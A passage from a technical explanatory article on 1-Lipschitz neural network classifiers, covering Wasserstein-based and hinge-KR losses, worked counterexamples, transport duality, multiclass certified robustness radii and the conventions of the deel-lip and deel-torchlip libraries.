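| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ReLU networks found about half the distance, and extra depth hardly helped. Doubling their scores would not correct the error, because networks whose activations do not preserve the gradient's length also distorted the shape of the function in a two-dimensional version of the test with three cones. FullSort's results were perfect, but Anil and colleagues found it often harder to train than MaxMin on other tasks.

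"Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation" estimated the Wasserstein distance between real images and the output of a trained generator, using networks with three layers of 720 units. With orthogonal weights, the estimates for MNIST were 1.40 with ReLU, 2.16 with MaxMin and 2.31 with GroupSort in groups of nine. For CIFAR-10 they were 1.39, 2.08 and 2.23. When only the largest singular value of each weight matrix was limited, the MaxMin estimates fell to 1.36 for MNIST and 1.62 for CIFAR-10, so the weight constraint mattered about as much as the activation. The true distances are unknown, and even the highest estimates could be well below them.

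All these estimates use finite samples. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits, the critic's values on training and validation images diverged with both clipping and the gradient penalty. A high KR value on the training set therefore doesn't guarantee that the classes are equally far apart on new examples.

### From the dual function to a classifier

Adding a constant to f changes both class means equally, so it leaves the KR value alone. The objective therefore doesn't determine where the score crosses zero, and a classifier needs a rule for choosing that point. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, subtract the midpoint of the two class means:

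f_c(x) = f(x) − ½(E_P f + E_Q f)

If f is optimal, f_c has mean W₁/2 on the positive class and −W₁/2 on the negative class. As with any single 1-Lipschitz score, the sign of f_c(x) gives the prediction and |f_c(x)| is a certified radius.

There is a good argument for expecting this classifier to be robust. Béthune and colleagues note that researchers usually assess robustness only on correctly classified examples. They regard the certificate as a kind of confidence too, and confidence in a wrong answer should count against a classifier. Their measure, mean certifiable robustness, adds the certificate |f(x)| when the prediction is right and subtracts it when the prediction is wrong. Both cases reduce to the label times the score, so for a class with label y the measure is the mean of y·f(x). Adding the two classes gives

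E_P f(x) + E_Q [−f(x)] = E_P f(x) − E_Q f(x),

which is the KR term. The function that attains the Wasserstein-1 distance therefore has the highest mean certifiable robustness of all 1-Lipschitz functions, and W₁ is the highest value that the two classes can reach together. (Béthune and colleagues also print W₁ as the minimum of the loss −y·f(x). The minimum is −W₁ if the loss adds the two class means and −W₁/2 if it averages them.)

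This measure also ignores the constant, which is its weakness. If we add a large enough number to every score, the classifier assigns every input to the positive class and gets half of a balanced dataset wrong. Its mean certifiable robustness is still the maximum, because the larger certificates on one class exactly offset the larger penalties on the other. Béthune and colleagues describe the KR optimum as "optimally robust", which is true by their measure, but the optimum may not be robust, or even correct, on most examples.

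### Why the best function can misclassify

Centring removes the extreme cases, but it does not solve the problem. Take four points on a line. The positive class has mass 0.6 at 0 and 0.4 at 2, and the negative class has mass 0.4 at 1 and 0.6 at 3. Each class makes up half the examples. The KR term is

0.6f(0) + 0.4f(2) − 0.4f(1) − 0.6f(3),

which we can rewrite as a sum over the three gaps:

0.6[f(0) − f(1)] + 0.2[f(1) − f(2)] + 0.6[f(2) − f(3)].

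Each bracket is at most 1 because neighbouring points are 1 apart. The maximum, which is the distance, is therefore 1.4. f reaches it only if the score falls by 1 across every gap, so f(x) = a − x for some constant a. The class means are a − 0.8 and a − 2.2, and centring gives f_c(x) = 1.5 − x. The negative point at 1 and the positive point at 2 are on the wrong sides of the threshold at 1.5, so 40% of the examples are misclassified.

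A different 1-Lipschitz function makes no errors. It alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 from point to point, with slope 1 or −1 in between. Its KR value is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.0, so it scores lower on the objective than the function that gets 40% wrong. The table also includes two other choices of a, which give the same KR value as the centred function.

| Function | Scores at 0, 1, 2, 3 | KR value | Error | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | At 1.5 |
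|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 − x (centred) | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 1.4 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 − x | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 | 1.4 | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| 4 − x | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Alternating | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A better threshold would halve the error, but no threshold brings it below 20%. However, the centred function certifies 60% of the examples at a radius of 1.5, where the alternating function certifies none. Someone who cared only about large perturbations might reasonably prefer the centred function.

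The errors follow from the transport plan. The optimal plan moves 0.4 of the positive mass at 0 to the point at 1 and the remaining 0.2 to the point at 3. It also moves the positive mass at 2 to 3. Because some mass moves from 0 to 3, the score must fall at slope 1 over that whole interval. It therefore falls between the negative point at 1 and the positive point at 2, where correct classification requires it to rise. Reversing the slope there would correct both errors but lower the KR value by 0.4.

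We can also see this from the gradient. The KR term is linear in the scores, so every example in a class has the same weight per unit of score, whether it is badly misclassified or already has a large certificate. As with any loss that rewards only the total margin, minimizing it means misclassifying an example whenever that gains even slightly more margin on other examples than it loses on that one.

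Other losses behave the same way at extreme settings. If no example's margin exceeds m, the hinge loss is m − y·f(x) on every example. With balanced classes, its average is m minus half the KR term, so a hinge loss with a very large margin leads to the same weak classifier, as Serrurier and colleagues observe. In the four-point example with m = 1.5, the average hinge loss is 0.8 for the centred function and 1.0 for the error-free one. Cross-entropy has the same limit at low temperature. When τ is small, log(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x))) is close to log 2 − τ·y·f(x)/2, so minimising it amounts to maximising the KR term. This helps to explain why accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell so far when Béthune and colleagues lowered the temperature.

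Béthune and colleagues prove that the pure KR classifier can have an error arbitrarily close to 50%, whatever constant we add to its scores, even when the classes do not overlap. Their construction places n positive points at 0, 4, 8, ... and n negative points at 3, 7, 11, ..., all with equal mass. The optimal transport plan moves each positive point to the negative point 3 units to its right, so the Wasserstein distance is 3 and the score must fall by exactly 3 within each pair. The score can then rise by at most 1 before the next positive point, which is 1 unit further right. Each positive point therefore scores at least 2 lower than the one before it.

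For any threshold T, a pair has both points on the correct side only if its positive score lies between T and T + 3, because its negative score is 3 lower and must fall below T. At most two positive scores fit in that range. Every other pair has exactly one point right, so the classifier gets at most n + 2 of the 2n points right. With 20 points in each class, that is 55%. Béthune and colleagues give 52.5%, which is correct only if the score rises too little between pairs for a second positive score to fit in the range, but accuracy approaches 50% as n grows in either case. However, a 1-Lipschitz function with scores of 0.5 on the positive points and −0.5 on the negative ones classifies every point correctly, with a KR value of 1 instead of 3.

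These examples are contrived, but the failure also appears on two moons, a standard toy dataset of two interleaved crescents that a curved boundary separates easily. Serrurier and colleagues trained a network on it with the KR term alone and centred the result. The two classes' scores overlapped, and the zero level was clearly not the best boundary, though it was better than random. They show this in a figure but give no error rate.

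The objective can strongly favour a poor boundary on this dataset. In the usual version, each crescent is a half-circle of radius 1, and their centres of mass are 1.26 apart. A linear score that falls at slope 1 along the line joining these centres has a KR value of 1.26. With the threshold halfway between the centres, it classifies only about 79% of the points correctly, because one end of each crescent lies on the wrong side. DEEL, a research programme that publishes software for 1-Lipschitz networks, trained a network on the same dataset with an added hinge term in its tutorial *Example 2*. That network reaches 99.9% accuracy with a KR value of only 0.79.

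## Adding the hinge term: the binary hinge-KR loss

Serrurier and colleagues repair the KR classifier by adding a hinge loss with weight α to the KR term. The result is the hinge-KR loss:

L(f) = −(E_P f − E_Q f) + α·E (m − y·f)₊

E_P and E_Q are the means over the positive and negative classes, as before. E without a subscript is the mean over all examples, and (s)₊ means max(0, s). Training minimises L over 1-Lipschitz networks. The original theorems use λ for α and fix m at 1.

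### Class means or single examples

Béthune and colleagues instead write the loss for one example and average it over the data:

−y·f(x) + α·max(0, m − y·f(x))

The same α has a different effect in the two forms. With balanced classes, the average of y·f(x) is half the KR value, so the per-example form gives the KR term half the weight. A hinge weight of 10 in the per-example form therefore leads to the same classifier as 20 in the class-mean form. The values of α below refer to the class-mean form unless stated otherwise.

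With unbalanced classes, no conversion of α makes the two forms agree. The class-mean form gives both classes the same total weight in the KR term, so adding a constant to every score leaves that term unchanged. The per-example form gives the larger class more weight, so shifting every score in that class's favour lowers the KR term without limit. Only the hinge loss on the smaller class can keep the total loss from falling too. Suppose 90% of the examples are positive and the scores have been shifted up so far that every negative example is badly misclassified. With each further unit, the positive examples lower the average loss by 0.9 and the negative ones raise it by 0.1(1 + α). If α is below 8, the loss keeps falling and has no minimum. In general, the per-example form needs an α of at least the ratio of the larger class size to the smaller, minus one.

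The class-mean form has a minimum for every α above zero, however unbalanced the classes. Serrurier and colleagues prove this for functions on a bounded domain. With m = 1, they show that no minimiser can have a score larger in magnitude than

1 + D + H(ψ)/min(p, 1 − p),

where D is the diameter of the domain, p is the share of positive examples, and H(ψ) is the average hinge loss of a function ψ that maximises the KR term alone. If a score were larger than this anywhere, the Lipschitz constraint would make all the scores large and give them the same sign. One class would then be entirely misclassified, and its hinge loss alone would exceed H(ψ). Since ψ also has the highest possible KR value, it would have a lower total loss. The search can therefore ignore functions with larger scores, and the remaining 1-Lipschitz functions form a compact set, on which the loss must reach a minimum. The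 theorem doesn't say that the minimiser is unique, and often it isn't.

In practice, balancing the batches avoids this problem. The deel-lip library's tutorial *Demo 2* draws half of each batch from each class. It trains a small network on the two moons dataset with α = 10 and a margin setting of 0.29. Training accuracy is 75.7% over the first epoch, 98.5% over the second and 98.9% over the tenth. By then the KR value is 0.99, about a fifth below the 1.26 that a classifier with a straight-line boundary can reach while misclassifying a fifth of the points.

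### How strongly each example pulls

In the per-example form, the derivative of the loss with respect to y·f(x) is −1 when y·f(x) is above m and −(1 + α) when it is below. Minimizing the KR term alone will misclassify an example if that raises the total of y·f(x) over all examples even slightly. With the hinge term added and α = 10, a change that lowers y·f(x) by 0.1 for an example below m reduces the loss only if it also raises y·f(x) by more than 1.1 in total across examples above m.

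As with the ordinary hinge loss, the pull inside the margin doesn't grow with the size of the error.

In the class-mean form with balanced classes, an example's pull has strength 2 outside the margin and 2 + α inside it, an increase by a factor of 1 + α/2. In the deel-lip tutorial that factor is 6. With unbalanced classes, the factor is 1 + αp for positive examples and 1 + α(1 − p) for negative ones. If 10% of the examples are positive and α = 10, the pull of a positive example doubles inside the margin and that of a negative example grows tenfold. A positive example then has nine times the KR pull of a negative one, but when both are inside the margin, its total pull is only 1.8 times as strong.

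Past the margin, the hinge loss has no gradient, but the hinge-KR loss still has the gradient of its KR term. In the earlier example with training points −1 and 1, the model f(x) = Wx + b and m = 0.5, the hinge loss was zero at both W = 0.5 and W = 1. The KR value is 2W, so the hinge-KR loss is minimized at W = 1, the largest slope the constraint allows. This loss doesn't determine b, because the KR term ignores constants and the hinge loss stays zero for any b between −0.5 and 0.5. A small margin can therefore leave the boundary closer to one class than it needs to be. Raising m to 1 leaves only b = 0, which puts the boundary midway between the two points.

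### What happens at the extremes

At α = 0, only the KR term remains. As α grows, the hinge loss dominates, but when several functions share the lowest hinge loss, minimizing the combined loss at very large α selects the one with the highest KR value. This is why W = 1 is optimal in the two-point example for every positive α.

A large α doesn't help if the margin is so large that no example reaches it. With balanced classes, the hinge loss is then equivalent to the KR term, and the total becomes

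L(f) = αm − (1 + α/2)(E_P f − E_Q f).

With unbalanced classes the equivalence fails, because the hinge term gives more weight to the larger class and shifts the scores in its favour until some reach the margin.

In *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields*, Coiffier and Béthune (2024) train a 1-Lipschitz network to represent a solid object by sampling points throughout the space and labelling each one as inside or outside the object. They prove that when α is large, any minimiser of the hinge-KR loss is close to the signed distance to the object's surface, even though training never uses a true distance.

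The reason is easiest to see when α is large and m is small, so that the score must have the right sign at nearly every point. The score is then zero on the surface, and because it is 1-Lipschitz, its magnitude can't exceed the distance to the surface. The KR term rewards larger scores of the right sign, so the optimal score has a magnitude equal to that distance at every point. Their loss weights each point by the sampling density there, but the argument is the same for any weighting. Image datasets differ because large gaps separate the classes, and the labels don't determine where in a gap the boundary belongs.

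### The four points again

The KR classifier misclassified 40% of the examples in the problem where 60% of the positive examples are at 0 and 40% are at 2, and 60% of the negative examples are at 3 and 40% are at 1.

We can solve the hinge-KR problem exactly. The problem looks the same if we reverse the line and swap the labels, so some minimiser has scores of the form u + 1, u, −u, −(u + 1), where u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The outer gaps fall at full slope because nothing is gained by a smaller drop. The two middle points are correct if u is negative and wrong if it is positive. With m = 0.5, the loss is

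L = −1.2 − 0.4u + 0.4α(0.5 + u).

The coefficient of u is 0.4(α − 1). When α is below 1, the loss is therefore lowest at u = 0.5, which is the centred KR function. When α is above 1, it is lowest at u = −0.5, the alternating function that makes no errors. When α = 1, every value of u gives the same loss.

| Margin m | Hinge weight α | Scores at 0, 1, 2, 3 | KR value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
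| any | below 1 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 1.4 | 40% |
| 0.5 | above 1 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.75 | above 1 | 0.75, −0.25, 0.25, −0.75 | 1.1 | 0% |
| 1 | above 1 | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 1.2 | 40% undecided |
| 1.25 | above 1 | 1.25, 0.25, −0.25, −1.25 | 1.3 | 40% |
| 1.5 | above 1 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 1.4 | 40% |

(When α is below 1, shifting all the scores by a small constant can give the same loss. With m = 0.5, some of these shifted functions misclassify only 20%.)

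Neighbouring points are 1 apart and belong to different classes, so their prediction margins can add up to at most 1. Both can reach m only if m is 0.5 or less. With a larger m, the points at 0 and 3 get a margin of exactly m because they hold more mass, which leaves 1 − m for the middle points. The middle points therefore have a score of zero at m = 1 and are misclassified when m is larger. Once α is above 1, raising it changes nothing in this example, so a larger hinge weight can't compensate for a margin that is too large.

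In the per-example form, the switch happens at α = 0.5 instead of 1.

### The transport problem behind the loss

The KR term on its own is the dual of a transport problem, and the hinge-KR loss is the dual of a modified one in which some points may send or receive extra mass. To derive it, write the hinge as a maximum over a weight w:

(m − y·f)₊ = max over w in [0, 1] of w(m − y·f)

The best w is 1 if the example is inside the margin and 0 if it is past it. Give every example its own weight w(x), substitute this into −L, and collect the terms that contain f:

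−L(f) = min over w of { E_P[(1 + αp·w)f] − E_Q[(1 + α(1 − p)w)f] − αm·E w }

For fixed weights, the first two terms are a KR term between two reweighted classes. The reweighting multiplies the mass at a positive point x by 1 + αp·w(x) and the mass at a negative point x by 1 + α(1 − p)w(x).

Minimising L means maximising −L over f. The expression in braces is linear in f and, separately, in w up to a constant, so a minimax theorem lets us choose f first for given weights and then find the best weights. If the reweighted classes have different total masses, adding a constant to f can make the expression as large as we like, so those weights can't give the minimum. If the totals are equal, the best f gives the cost of transporting one reweighted class to the other. Let s be the extra mass in each class. Then α·E w = 2s, because E w covers both classes, and we get

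max over f of −L(f) = min over plans π of { total cost of π − 2m(mass of π − 1) }.

The plan must move at least the original mass at every point. It may move up to 1 + αp times that mass at a positive point and up to 1 + α(1 − p) times that mass at a negative one. With balanced classes, the limit is 1 + α/2 for both.

Matching an extra unit of mass between two points gains 2m but loses the distance between them, so it improves the objective if they are less than 2m apart. Such pairs gain weight, and they are also the hardest to classify. The hinge-KR classifier can therefore also be understood as a KR classifier for a dataset in which examples inside the margin count for more. Examples past the margin keep their original mass, those inside it have the maximum, and those exactly at the margin can have any mass in between.

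We can check both sides of the equation on the four-point example with m = 1 and α = 2. The scores 1, 0, 0, −1 have a KR value of 1.2 and an average hinge loss of 0.4, so −L = 1.2 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. On the transport side, each point may have up to twice its original mass. The best plan moves 0.8 from 0 to 1 and 0.8 from 2 to 3, for a transport cost of 1.6. The extra mass of 0.6 reduces the total by 1.2, which again gives 0.4. The masses of the middle points have doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, as expected for points inside the margin.

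The plan also explains why the errors disappear when m = 0.5. The KR classifier's errors came from the mass that has to travel from 0 to 3. To remove that route, the mass at 1 has to grow from 0.4 to 0.6, a factor of 1.5. The limit on this factor, 1 + α/2, reaches 1.5 at α = 1, where the solution switches.

Serrurier and colleagues' published transport theorem differs from this derivation. For m = 1, they add the masses of π's two marginals to the cost and subtract 1, whereas the derivation subtracts the masses and adds 2. They also allow the mass at a positive point to range from p to p(1 + α) times its original value, instead of from 1 to 1 + αp, and print corresponding limits for the negative class. The formula is the same in the conference version and the preprint. In the four-point example with α = 2, the formula gives 0.7 but the loss is 0.4, so the equality can't be right as printed.

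This is probably a mistake in the theorem's statement, not in the idea. Later proofs in the preprint's appendix subtract the mass terms. The appendix also explains that the modified problem gives more weight to the closest pairs, which is what happens when the objective rewards extra mass.

### Slope 1 and exact certificates

Serrurier and colleagues prove that the hinge-KR problem has at least one solution whose gradient has length 1 almost surely, if the optimal plan has a density. The proof reuses the argument for the KR term, which is based on the straight lines between matched pairs.

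The density assumption rules out mass that stays in place and ensures that f has a gradient at almost every point the plan uses. A finite training set doesn't satisfy the assumption, because its mass is concentrated at separate points. As with the KR term, the slope can be smaller away from the transport routes. In the four-point example with m = 1, the score falls at slope 1 from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, but it has the same value at 1 and 2, and no mass travels between those two points.

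The optimal function f has slope 1 along the routes, which makes some of its certificates exact. If the plan matches a positive example x with a negative example z and f classifies both correctly, moving x a distance f(x) towards z reaches the decision boundary. A trained network's slope may be less than 1, so this may not hold for it.

Serrurier and colleagues therefore use gradient norm preserving layers for their hinge-KR networks. On the two moons dataset, the two classes' scores no longer overlap, the zero level is close to the best boundary, and scores near the data are close to the distance from that boundary.

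### When the loss guarantees a perfect classifier

Serrurier and colleagues also state that minimising the hinge-KR loss gives a perfect classifier when the classes are balanced and far enough apart. Their proposition uses a margin of 1 and functions with Lipschitz constant 1/ε. Rescaled to 1-Lipschitz functions, the separation condition is that every positive example is more than 2m from every negative one. Every minimiser then has zero hinge loss for any α ≥ 0.

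This can't be true for every α. At α = 0 it would mean the KR classifier always separates such classes, which the paper's own two-moons experiment contradicts. The four-point example is a counterexample for any α below 1. With m = 0.4, opposite classes are at least 1 apart, which is more than 2m = 0.8, but the centred KR function is still a minimiser and misclassifies 40%.

Adding mass can help even when all pairs are more than 2m apart, because it can shorten the routes of the mass already there. The proof in the preprint by Serrurier and colleagues assumes that it never helps in this case. In the four-point example, add a small amount δ to the points at 1 and 2. An amount δ that traveled from 0 to 3 can now stop at 1, while the extra mass at 2 travels to 3. The plan moves more mass, but the total mass times distance for these routes falls from 3δ to 2δ, even before counting the reward of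 2mδ.

A weaker version of the proposition does hold. If the smallest distance d between the classes is at least 2m, some 1-Lipschitz function g has zero hinge loss. Half the difference between the distance to the negative class and the distance to the positive class is one such function. Its KR value is at least 2m, because every positive example scores at least m and every negative one at most −m. A minimiser f can't have a higher loss than g, so α times its average hinge loss is at most W₁ − 2m. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least m, and therefore

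error ≤ (W₁ − 2m)/(αm).

For the four points with m = 0.5, this bound gives an error of at most 0.8/α, or 8% at α = 10. The bound is loose, since the true error is zero just above α = 1, but it shows that the error must go to zero as α grows. On a finite training set, the error reaches exactly zero at some finite α, because the problem is a linear program and a large enough penalty on the hinge loss enforces the margin exactly. These results apply to the best 1-Lipschitz function on the training distribution, which a trained network may not reach.

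A modest α can remove every error even where the KR classifier is close to chance. In Béthune and colleagues' construction, positive points at 0, 4, 8, ... alternate with negative points at 3, 7, 11, .... Points of opposite classes are at least 1 apart, so m = 0.5 is possible. Solving the transport problem shows that any α above 2 removes every error, however many points there are. The negative point at 3 then receives the mass from both of its positive neighbours, at 0 and 4, so its mass must double, which is within the limit of 1 + α/2 when α is at least 2. Other datasets may need a much larger α.

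*On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) restates the result with the condition that m is less than twice the smallest distance between the classes. The original condition, in the same terms, is that m is less than half that distance, so the restated limit is four times too high. In the four-point example, the smallest distance is 1, so the restated condition would allow m = 1.25. With that margin, the classifier misclassifies the middle points at every α above 1. For α below 1, the centred KR function is a minimiser, and it misclassifies them too.

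## Extending the hinge-KR loss to many classes

The binary hinge-KR loss takes a single score, but a network with more than two classes outputs one score per class. Serrurier and colleagues train each score to separate its own class from all the others. Béthune and colleagues apply the binary loss to the prediction margin instead. With three or more classes, the two losses can differ widely on the same scores.

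### One class against the rest

Let f_k be the score of class k, P_k the distribution of that class's examples and ¬P_k the distribution of all other examples. The one-against-rest loss of Serrurier and colleagues is

L_rest = Σ_k [ −(E_{P_k} f_k − E_{¬P_k} f_k) + α·E (m − y_k·f_k)₊ ],

where y_k is +1 for examples of class k and −1 for the others. Each term in the sum is a binary hinge-KR loss in class-mean form, so the binary theory, including the transport problem, applies to each score separately.

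An example has zero hinge loss only if its true class scores at least m and every other class scores at most −m. The prediction margin is then at least 2m.

### The binary loss on the prediction margin

Béthune and colleagues start from mean certifiable robustness, which they extend to many classes by averaging the prediction margin

R = f_t − max_{i≠t} f_i,

where t is the true class. Their loss for one example is

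L_margin = −R + α·max(0, m − R).

(The published definition has "arg max", which gives the index of a class, but it should use the maximum score.) The hinge part is zero once R reaches m, so for the same m it requires only half the gap that L_rest does.

With two classes, both losses reduce to the binary one. The second term of L_rest is the first with f₁ replaced by −f₂, so if f₁ minimises the first term, f₂ = −f₁ minimises the second. In L_margin, R is the label times f₁ − f₂, which is twice a 1-Lipschitz function, so the loss is twice the per-example binary loss with margin m/2. If the classes are balanced, L_margin with α = 10 and m = 0.2 therefore leads to the same classifier as L_rest with α = 20 and m = 0.1. Even in this case, using the same α and m for both losses does not give a like-for-like comparison.

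### The same scores under both losses

For the scores (0.90, 0.75, 0.30), with the first class true, m = 0.2 and α = 10, the prediction margin is 0.15, so L_margin is −0.15 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.35. The table uses the per-example form of L_rest, without class weights.

| | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 | |
| KR part | −0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
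| Hinge loss | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| KR part + 10 × hinge loss | −0.90 | 10.25 | 5.30 | 14.65 |

If the three classes were equally common, using class means would change the total only to 13.4. Almost all of that total comes from the positive scores of the two wrong classes, even though the ranking is correct and the prediction margin is 0.15, just short of 0.2.

Subtracting 0.95 from every score gives (−0.05, −0.20, −0.65), which makes the true class's score negative. The ranking, the prediction margin and L_margin stay the same, but L_rest falls from 14.65 to 1.70, the lowest value possible when all scores are shifted by the same amount.

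At the original scores, the gradient of L_margin is (−11, 11, 0), so gradient descent raises the true class's score and lowers that of the highest-scoring wrong class by the same amount. The gradient of L_rest is (−1, 11, 11), so gradient descent lowers each wrong class's score 11 times as much as it raises the true class's.

L_rest is not always harder to satisfy. The last layer's biases can supply any shift in the scores that suits the whole dataset, without using any of the limited slope. And if every pair of examples from different classes is at least 2ε apart, scores that are each 1-Lipschitz can bring the hinge part of either loss to zero at a certified radius of ε. The losses differ when some examples can't meet the margin. Training with L_rest can then use part of the limited slope to move scores to the correct side of zero, which doesn't change the prediction if the correct class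 already has the highest score.

Ambiguous inputs are a problem for both losses. With ten equally common classes and no slope limit, L_rest raises the most likely class's score above −m only if that class has a probability above 36% at α = 10, or 46% at α = 50. Otherwise, its score can tie with those of other classes at −m. L_margin leaves the top classes tied unless one has a probability above 50%, regardless of α. This gives L_rest a slight advantage, though it matters little for datasets whose labels are nearly always clear.

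Béthune and colleagues report that training with L_margin took less time and gave higher robust accuracy than one-against-rest training. They give no figures or settings for this comparison. If they used the same m and α for both losses, some of the difference may have come from the settings. The result is a reason to try L_margin first, but it isn't strong evidence that L_margin is better.

### What each score certifies

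The two papers seem to disagree about whether one-against-rest training gives certificates. Béthune and colleagues argue that it "fails to yield meaningful certificates", because the highest score determines the prediction and the decision boundary is no longer where a single score equals zero. Serrurier and colleagues certify a robustness radius of half the gap between the two highest scores.

When each class score is 1-Lipschitz, half the gap between the two highest scores is a valid certified radius, whatever the training loss. Béthune and colleagues also use this radius. They correctly object to a different certificate, the absolute value of a single score, which is valid for two classes but not for more.

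For example, suppose the input is one number x and the scores are 0.90 − x, 0.75 + x and 0.30. At x = 0, the top score is 0.90 and its gap to the second score is 0.15. Increasing x to 0.075 makes these two scores equal, and any further increase changes the prediction. The correct radius is therefore 0.075, half the original gap. Using the top score as the radius would overstate the certificate by a factor of twelve.

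Single scores are safer to interpret when exactly one of them is positive. Half the gap is then the average of the top score and the runner-up's distance below zero, so the smaller of these two numbers is also a valid radius. But it is never larger than half the gap, so there is no reason to use it as the certificate.

The objection still has some merit as a criticism of the training objective. The KR part of L_rest rewards moving every score away from zero in the right direction, including the scores of classes far from the top two, which don't affect the certificate. L_margin rewards exactly the quantity the certificate uses.

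### Normalising the last layer

In most networks of this kind, the classes share every layer except the last. We assume that the features h(x) entering the last layer are a 1-Lipschitz function of x. The score of class k is w_k·h(x) + b_k, where w_k is the k-th row of the last weight matrix.

Serrurier and colleagues scale each row of the last layer's weight matrix to length 1. Each score is then 1-Lipschitz and can reach slope 1, but the vector of scores can have a larger Lipschitz constant. Making the rows orthonormal keeps their length at 1 and also makes the vector 1-Lipschitz, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2 instead of 2. Orthonormal rows require at least as many features as classes. Dividing the whole matrix by its largest singular value also makes the vector 1-Lipschitz, but can leave individual scores with slopes well below 1.

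The smaller divisor doesn't necessarily give larger certificates because, as Serrurier and colleagues point out, constraining the whole vector also limits the size of the gap. For two inputs from different classes at distance d, the prediction margins sum to at most √2·d if the vector is 1-Lipschitz and 2d if the scores are only separately 1-Lipschitz. If the network classifies both inputs correctly, their certified radii therefore sum to at most d in either case.

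For a trained network with unit-length rows, dividing by 2 is often needlessly cautious. The gap between classes i and j is (w_i − w_j)·h(x) plus a constant, so its Lipschitz constant is at most ‖w_i − w_j‖. If c is the predicted class, a valid certified radius is therefore

min over j ≠ c of (f_c − f_j)/‖w_c − w_j‖.

The divisor is 2 only when the two rows point in opposite directions, and it is √2 when they are orthogonal. For ten unit-length rows spread as evenly as possible, every divisor is 1.49, so the radii are 34% larger than half the gap. The minimum must be taken over all rival classes, because the class with the second-highest score may not give the smallest ratio.

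The tutorials for deel-lip and its PyTorch counterpart divide the last layer's weights by their Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Both tutorials explain that this is the same as dividing by the largest singular value when there is only one output, but the two differ when there are several. If ten orthogonal rows have equal length, this division leaves each row with length 0.32, so no score can have a slope above 0.32. The normalisation has to apply to each row separately.

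Sharing the features also has a theoretical drawback. With a separate network for each class, half the gap can equal the true distance to the decision boundary everywhere if each class's score is the signed distance to the edge of its own region. If x lies at distance d from the nearest other region, its own class then has score d and the class of that other region has score −d.

Shared features can't always produce these scores. Suppose class 1 occupies the numbers below 0, class 2 those between 0 and 1, and class 3 those above 1. Just above 0, the signed distances for classes 1 and 2 have slopes −1 and +1, which is possible with shared features only if w₁ = −w₂. Above 1, both slopes are −1, which requires w₁ = w₂. No pair of unit-length rows satisfies both conditions. This limitation may matter little in practice, since Béthune and colleagues report that sharing every layer except the last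 did no harm in their early experiments.

### Class imbalance and batches

One-against-rest training creates class imbalance even when the dataset is balanced. With K equally common classes, each binary problem has K − 1 negative examples for every positive one. The class means in L_rest compensate for this in the KR part, but the hinge part averages over all examples, so negatives dominate it.

Implementing L_rest as a plain average over examples would therefore be a mistake unless α is large. Once the scores are low enough, lowering all of them by one more unit adds 1 + α to an example's loss through its true class and subtracts K − 1 through the wrong classes. If α is below K − 2, training can therefore lower the loss indefinitely by pushing all the scores down. The threshold K − 2 is 8 for ten classes and 98 for a hundred.

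L_margin doesn't have this problem, because lowering every score equally doesn't change R. But raising the score of a single class can still keep the loss from reaching a minimum if that class is common enough. To prevent this, as with the per-example binary loss, α must be at least one less than the ratio of that class's size to the combined size of the others, so any α works when no class makes up more than half the data. Béthune and colleagues state that the minimum is always attained, without mentioning this condition.

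L_rest also depends on how batches are sampled, because it uses class means. The equal split in the binary deel-lip tutorial can't work for every one-against-rest problem at once, because each example is positive in one problem and negative in all the others. The best available option is to sample equally from all K classes.

Serrurier and colleagues used batches of 256 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, or about 26 images per class. With 100 classes, the same batch size would give fewer than three per class. Under random sampling, each class would be missing from about 8% of batches, and its KR part would then have no positive examples to average. A missing class is very rare at a batch size of 1,000, which Béthune and colleagues used for CIFAR-100 with random labels.

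According to DEEL's documentation, users who train on several GPUs with any loss that has a KR term need to turn on a multi-GPU option and pre-process the labels first. This is probably because each GPU receives only part of the batch, from which the class counts for the whole batch can't be computed. L_margin doesn't use class counts, so an ordinary average over examples is enough.

### Using the libraries

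DEEL publishes deel-lip for TensorFlow and an equivalent library, deel-torchlip, for PyTorch. In deel-lip, MulticlassHKR is the one-against-rest loss. It computes the binary loss for each class and averages the results, with defaults of α = 10 and m = 1. Averaging instead of summing divides the loss by K but doesn't change which network minimises it.

The names of the hinge losses are easy to confuse. According to DEEL, MulticlassHinge applies the binary hinge loss to each score separately and differs from the usual multiclass hinge loss. CategoricalHinge and MultiMargin are the ones based on gaps between scores. MultiMargin matches PyTorch's loss of that name, which sums the penalties over all wrong classes and divides by K. L_margin isn't in the documented list, but it takes only a few lines of code.

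The two libraries' tutorials use different conventions for the hinge weight. In DEEL's formula for the TensorFlow loss, α multiplies only the hinge term, as in the formulas above. The values logged in the deel-lip tutorial closely match this formula with α = 10. In the last epoch, the KR value is 0.9859 and the hinge loss is 0.0165, which gives −0.9859 + 10 × 0.0165 = −0.8209. The logged total is −0.8207.

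The PyTorch tutorial by DEEL sets α to 0.98 and logs a KR value of 0.79 and a hinge loss of 0.001 in its last epoch. The TensorFlow formula would give about −0.79, but the logged loss is −0.0158. The numbers fit a different formula:

α·hinge loss − (1 − α)·KR term

This gives about −0.015. The small remaining difference is unsurprising because the tutorial logs the total for only the last batch. Under this convention, α lies between 0 and 1, and the equivalent hinge weight is α/(1 − α), which is 49 for α = 0.98. Conversely, a hinge weight of a corresponds to α = a/(1 + a), so a weight of 10 gives α ≈ 0.909, and the weight of 50 that Serrurier and colleagues used gives α ≈ 0.980.

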